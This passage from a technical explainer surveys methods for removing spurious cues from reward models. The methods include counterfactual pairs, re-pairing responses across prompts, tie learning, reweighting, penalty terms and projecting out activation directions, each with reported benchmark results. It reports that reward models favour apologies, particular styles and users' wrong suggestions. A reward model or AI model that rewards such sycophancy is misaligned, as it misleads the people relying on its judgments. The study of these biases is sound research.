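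But pairs in a single style don't penalise a preference for that style, for the same reason that deleting "sorry" doesn't remove a bonus for it. A second version of each solution, beginning "I need to find the sum", solves this. Pairing both versions of the correct solution with both versions of the wrong one gives four pairs:

| Correct solution | Wrong solution | What style favours |
|---|---|---|
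| Terse, 420 | Terse, 400 | Neither |
| Wordy, 420 | Wordy, 400 | Neither |
| Terse, 420 | Wordy, 400 | Correct solution, if the model likes terse writing |
| Wordy, 420 | Terse, 400 | Wrong solution, if the model likes terse writing |

The discordant ratio for terseness is now 1. The same design would work for boxes and for "step by step". The design depends on rewrites that neither fix the original error nor add a new one, and checking the final answer catches only some of the rewrites that do either.

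### Pairing responses with other prompts

These methods require someone to identify the cue first. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by reusing responses from other prompts. It gives each prompt four extra responses, taken from two other pairs. A response written for the prompt is labelled better than one written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts count as a tie. This adds 14 comparisons to each original pair.

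In the invented safety dataset, "sorry" is in 30% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones. The new comparisons pair on-topic responses with off-topic ones, and both sides draw equally on the chosen and rejected responses, so the word is equally common on each side. Across the dataset, these comparisons add about 1,280 discordant pairs in each direction, and the ties add the equivalent of another 940 in each. The split changes from 250 versus 50 to about 2,470 versus 2,270, and the best bonus for the word drops from 1.61 points to 0.08. The bonus for any other feature that predicts the label without the prompt would shrink in the same way.

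Liu and colleagues used only some of the new comparisons, keeping those that an ordinary reward model got clearly wrong. That increased the training data from 700,000 examples to 2.4 million. They trained both reward models from Gemma 2 9B, with these results on RewardBench:

| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
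| With re-paired responses | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning didn't benefit because maths and code are less affected by such artefacts. But style is a strong cue in RewardBench's maths pairs, so a model that relied less on style could lose accuracy there without getting worse at maths. The new comparisons also give the model little practice in finding errors, since it can decide them by topic alone.

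The labelling rule is risky for safety data because it assumes that a rejected response is still acceptable for its prompt. The rejected response to the prompt about the neighbour's car gives instructions for breaking in. The rule would label those instructions as better than "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" taken from another prompt, even though that refusal would also suit the car prompt.

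Safety accuracy rose anyway. Perhaps few training pairs had this problem, since the main safety dataset in the mixture supplied fewer than 27,000 pairs. The same rule also discourages needless refusals, so accuracy may have risen on harmless prompts and fallen on prompts that should be refused.

Liu and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of chosen responses. They then added it to some of a policy's responses and used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64. The reward model trained with re-paired responses picked responses containing the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did.

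In a separate test without the planted phrase, they trained policies with DPO on responses labelled by each reward model. Re-pairing raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 33.5% to 52.5%. Without the ties, the win rate was still 51.7%, so most of the benefit came from comparing on-topic with off-topic responses.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found re-pairing effective. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses pairs in which a language model has changed a response's real quality. Those changes can alter the style by accident, so it also includes pairs of off-topic responses labelled as ties.

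### Ties between two versions of a response

A tie can also compare two versions of the same response, such as a refusal with and without "sorry". If the model's margin between them is $m$, the loss on the tie is

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln \sigma(m) + \ln \sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \ell'(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right)$$

The loss is lowest at $m = 0$, and its slope shows how strongly training pushes the margin back towards zero. The slope is 0.33 at a margin of 1.6 and 0.48 at a margin of 4. It is 0 at a margin of zero, so training on a tie does not change a model that already scores the two versions equally.

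In the crude model, each tie adds half a pair to each side of the count. Adding 200 ties to the invented dataset makes the split 350 to 150, which lowers the bonus to 0.85 points. Adding 1,000 ties instead lowers it to 0.31. Ties reduce the bonus more slowly than pairs in which the apology is wrong, but they can't turn it into a penalty.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) studied which ties to add when a developer can add only a few. One method estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much adding it would reduce the model's reliance on the cue after the rest of the training has adjusted. This matters because a tie that weakens one cue can strengthen another. The calculation needs gradients and an estimate of the loss function's curvature, so they also tried choosing the ties with the largest margins, in either direction, which requires only scoring the responses.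 Under their assumptions about how the cues vary, this is the best choice on average when only the margins are known.

They tested both methods on 5,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, where the safer response is always labelled as preferred. For each pair, they drew two different numbers from 0 to 8 and used one for each response as the number of blue diamonds to insert. The safer response got the higher number with probability 0.95, and otherwise a coin toss decided which response got it. The safer response therefore had more diamonds in 97.5% of pairs. Each tie compared a safe response with the same text without the diamonds.

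Moya and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B with DPO, so the margins are differences in implicit reward. The first results column below covers test pairs in which the safer response usually has fewer diamonds. The second covers pairs in which the diamonds don't indicate which response is safer.

| Ties added | Diamonds mislead | Diamonds carry no information |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 59.3% | 77.5% |
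| 500 with the largest margins | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 75.5% | 84.0% |

Without ties, accuracy was 71.1% on pairs where the diamonds carried no information. On average, 500 ties with the largest margins worked better than 750 random ones. With 500 ties, the influence method, which needs more compute, reached 79.5% on the pairs with uninformative diamonds, slightly below the simpler method.

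On test pairs like the training ones, accuracy fell from 96.1% without ties to 92.6% with them. Counting diamonds would give the right answer on about 97.5% of those pairs, so some of the original accuracy probably came from the diamonds. The model would also be less accurate on future data with the same pattern, but this doesn't mean it got worse at judging safety.

Removing the reliance required restarting training from the original language model. With all the ties included, this reduced the average squared margin between versions with and without diamonds from 20.7 to 0.7, which corresponds to a typical margin falling from about 4.5 points to 0.8. Continuing to train the existing model with the same ties raised accuracy on the uninformative pairs to 81.7% but also raised the squared margin to 24.7, so the accuracy gain alone would have overstated the remedy's success.

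The evidence comes from three runs of one small model and a single run of Qwen3 4B, which showed a similar advantage for the selected ties. Scalar reward models may respond differently, since Razin and colleagues found in their experiments that these models depended much less on exact wording than implicit reward models did.

Apologies are also harder to handle than blue diamonds. Two responses that differ only in diamonds are equally good because the diamonds have no meaning, but an apology has meaning, and OpenAI's rules ask for one in some refusals. A developer who labels the versions of a response with and without "sorry" as a tie has decided that courtesy shouldn't affect the score. That may be reasonable for a reward model that judges only safety, but not for one that also judges tone.

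### Changing how much each pair counts

Developers can also keep the existing pairs and give some of them more weight. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how much each training pair affected a reward model's losses on the easy, normal and hard comparisons in RM-BENCH. They then calculated weights that should improve accuracy on the hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong response, and reduce it on the easy ones, where style favours the correct response, and retrained the model with those weights.

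For a model based on Gemma 2 9B, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard comparisons and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones. The average barely changed, as one would expect if the model used style less but judged content no better. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. RewardBench 2 is the more independent check because RM-BENCH also supplied the targets for the weights.

One side effect was a large drop in performance on harmless prompts that sound alarming. Wang and colleagues traced most of it to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this by removing them. They then set separate targets for each type of prompt, which raised average RM-BENCH accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

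### Penalties in the training objective

An alternative is to leave the pairs alone and penalise reliance on the cue during training, as Wu and colleagues did for differences between paraphrases. The 2025 method by Ye and colleagues does this for several shortcuts at once. Its loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}}^{(i)} - r_{\text{rejected}}^{(i)} - \lambda_1 K_i\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2$$

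where $K_i$ measures how similar the two responses are in their shortcut features and $\rho_j$ is the correlation between reward and feature $j$ across a batch of responses. The first addition demands a wider margin when the responses have similar features, so that those features can't explain the preference. The second penalises any correlation between the reward and a feature, whether positive or negative.

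Both penalties are mild, since Ye and colleagues never set $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ above 0.1. At a margin of zero, the first penalty strengthens the training signal by at most 5%. The second adds at most 0.025 to the loss for a correlation of 0.5 with one feature.

The features include length, vocabulary variety and tone, along with GPT-4o's ratings for sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. None of them measures apologies, refusals or maths formatting. Helpfulness is a strange choice because a good reward model should score helpful responses higher, and penalising that correlation would work against the model's purpose.

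On RewardBench, a Llama 3 8B model trained with this loss averaged 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for a standard one. (The published table also gives the standard model's average as 83.6%, but its four category scores average 84.7%.) The safety score rose from 87.8% to 91.1% and the reasoning score from 86.4% to 93.1%, while the score for ordinary chat fell by 0.7 points.

The evidence that the method removed shortcuts is weaker. Ye and colleagues report near-zero correlations between reward and each of length, tone and sycophancy on RM-BENCH. But their model scored 90.6% on the easy comparisons and 46.9% on the hard ones. This 43.7-point gap is slightly larger than the 42.4-point gap for Skywork's model in the same table, so style still had a strong effect.

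Both results can be true because a correlation across all responses mixes different prompts, while the easy and hard scores compare responses to the same prompt. A model could give long and short responses similar scores on average but still score the longer response higher on most prompts, if it gives lower scores overall on prompts that tend to get long responses. Markdown formatting, which wasn't among the main features, could also explain part of the gap.

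*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests another change to the objective by planting a flattering phrase in the training data. In 40% of the training pairs, the phrase appears in the chosen response with probability 70% and in the rejected one with probability 30%. The method reduced the phrase's influence in this test. As with the diamonds, the experimenters knew the cue in advance.

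### Editing a finished reward model

Removing a bias from a finished reward model avoids retraining. Using a panel of judges also avoids retraining, but leaves each judge's bias in place. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models for biases involving length, hedges, answer position, agreement with the user and the writing styles of particular language models. Every model showed all five biases, though not always in the same direction.

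The method for removing them works on the activations, the list of numbers $h$ that the model computes just before its final score. For hedges, the researchers compared answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" with the same answers stated directly. The difference between the average activations, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$. They then removed that direction from every new response's activations:

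$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the final layer computes the score as $w \cdot h$, projecting out the unit vector $p$ subtracts $(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$ from the score. This removes any contribution that hedging made along that direction, along with anything else the model represented there.

The edit worked well for hedges, reducing all five models' preference for direct wrong answers over hedged ones. Afterwards, models still preferred a direct answer to a hedged one when they could rank the plain answers correctly, but preferred the hedged answer when they couldn't.

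In a related test with stated confidence levels, removing the full direction raised the correlation between the confidence level a model preferred and the correctness of its answers from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing half of the direction left the second model's correlation at 0.35. The direction apparently carried useful information as well as bias in that model.

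In the length results, an older model preferred verbose answers. Several newer models, trained on data selected to reduce that preference, overcorrected and penalised correct answers for being verbose. The edit narrowed the gap in both cases and made scores depend less on answer position in three of the five models.

Removing the directions for length, hedging and position together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, but the researchers' statistical test ruled out only a loss of 5 points or more. When models chose the best of 64 solutions to school maths problems, removing the length direction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

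The bias toward agreeing with the user was hard to remove. Even on questions they could answer correctly, the reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. *One Bias After Another* groups sensitivity to a language model's style with this bias, reporting correlations of about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles.

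None of these tests covered apologies. A developer could find a direction for "sorry" by comparing refusals that differ only in that word, and then check whether removing the direction made the reward model worse at recognising refusals. Maths wording may be harder to correct this way. If "Let me help you solve this step by step" predicts correctness because a stronger model uses it more often, the phrase is part of that model's writing style, and writing style is one of the biases that resisted removal.

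Other methods edit different parts of the finished model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds neurons whose activity correlates with five common surface features and sets those neurons to their median values. *HARVE* (2026) changes the final layer's weights, using several directions at once. In tests on eight reward models, failures appeared to involve combinations of directions more than isolated surface cues, so removing a single direction for "sorry" might leave much of the problem.
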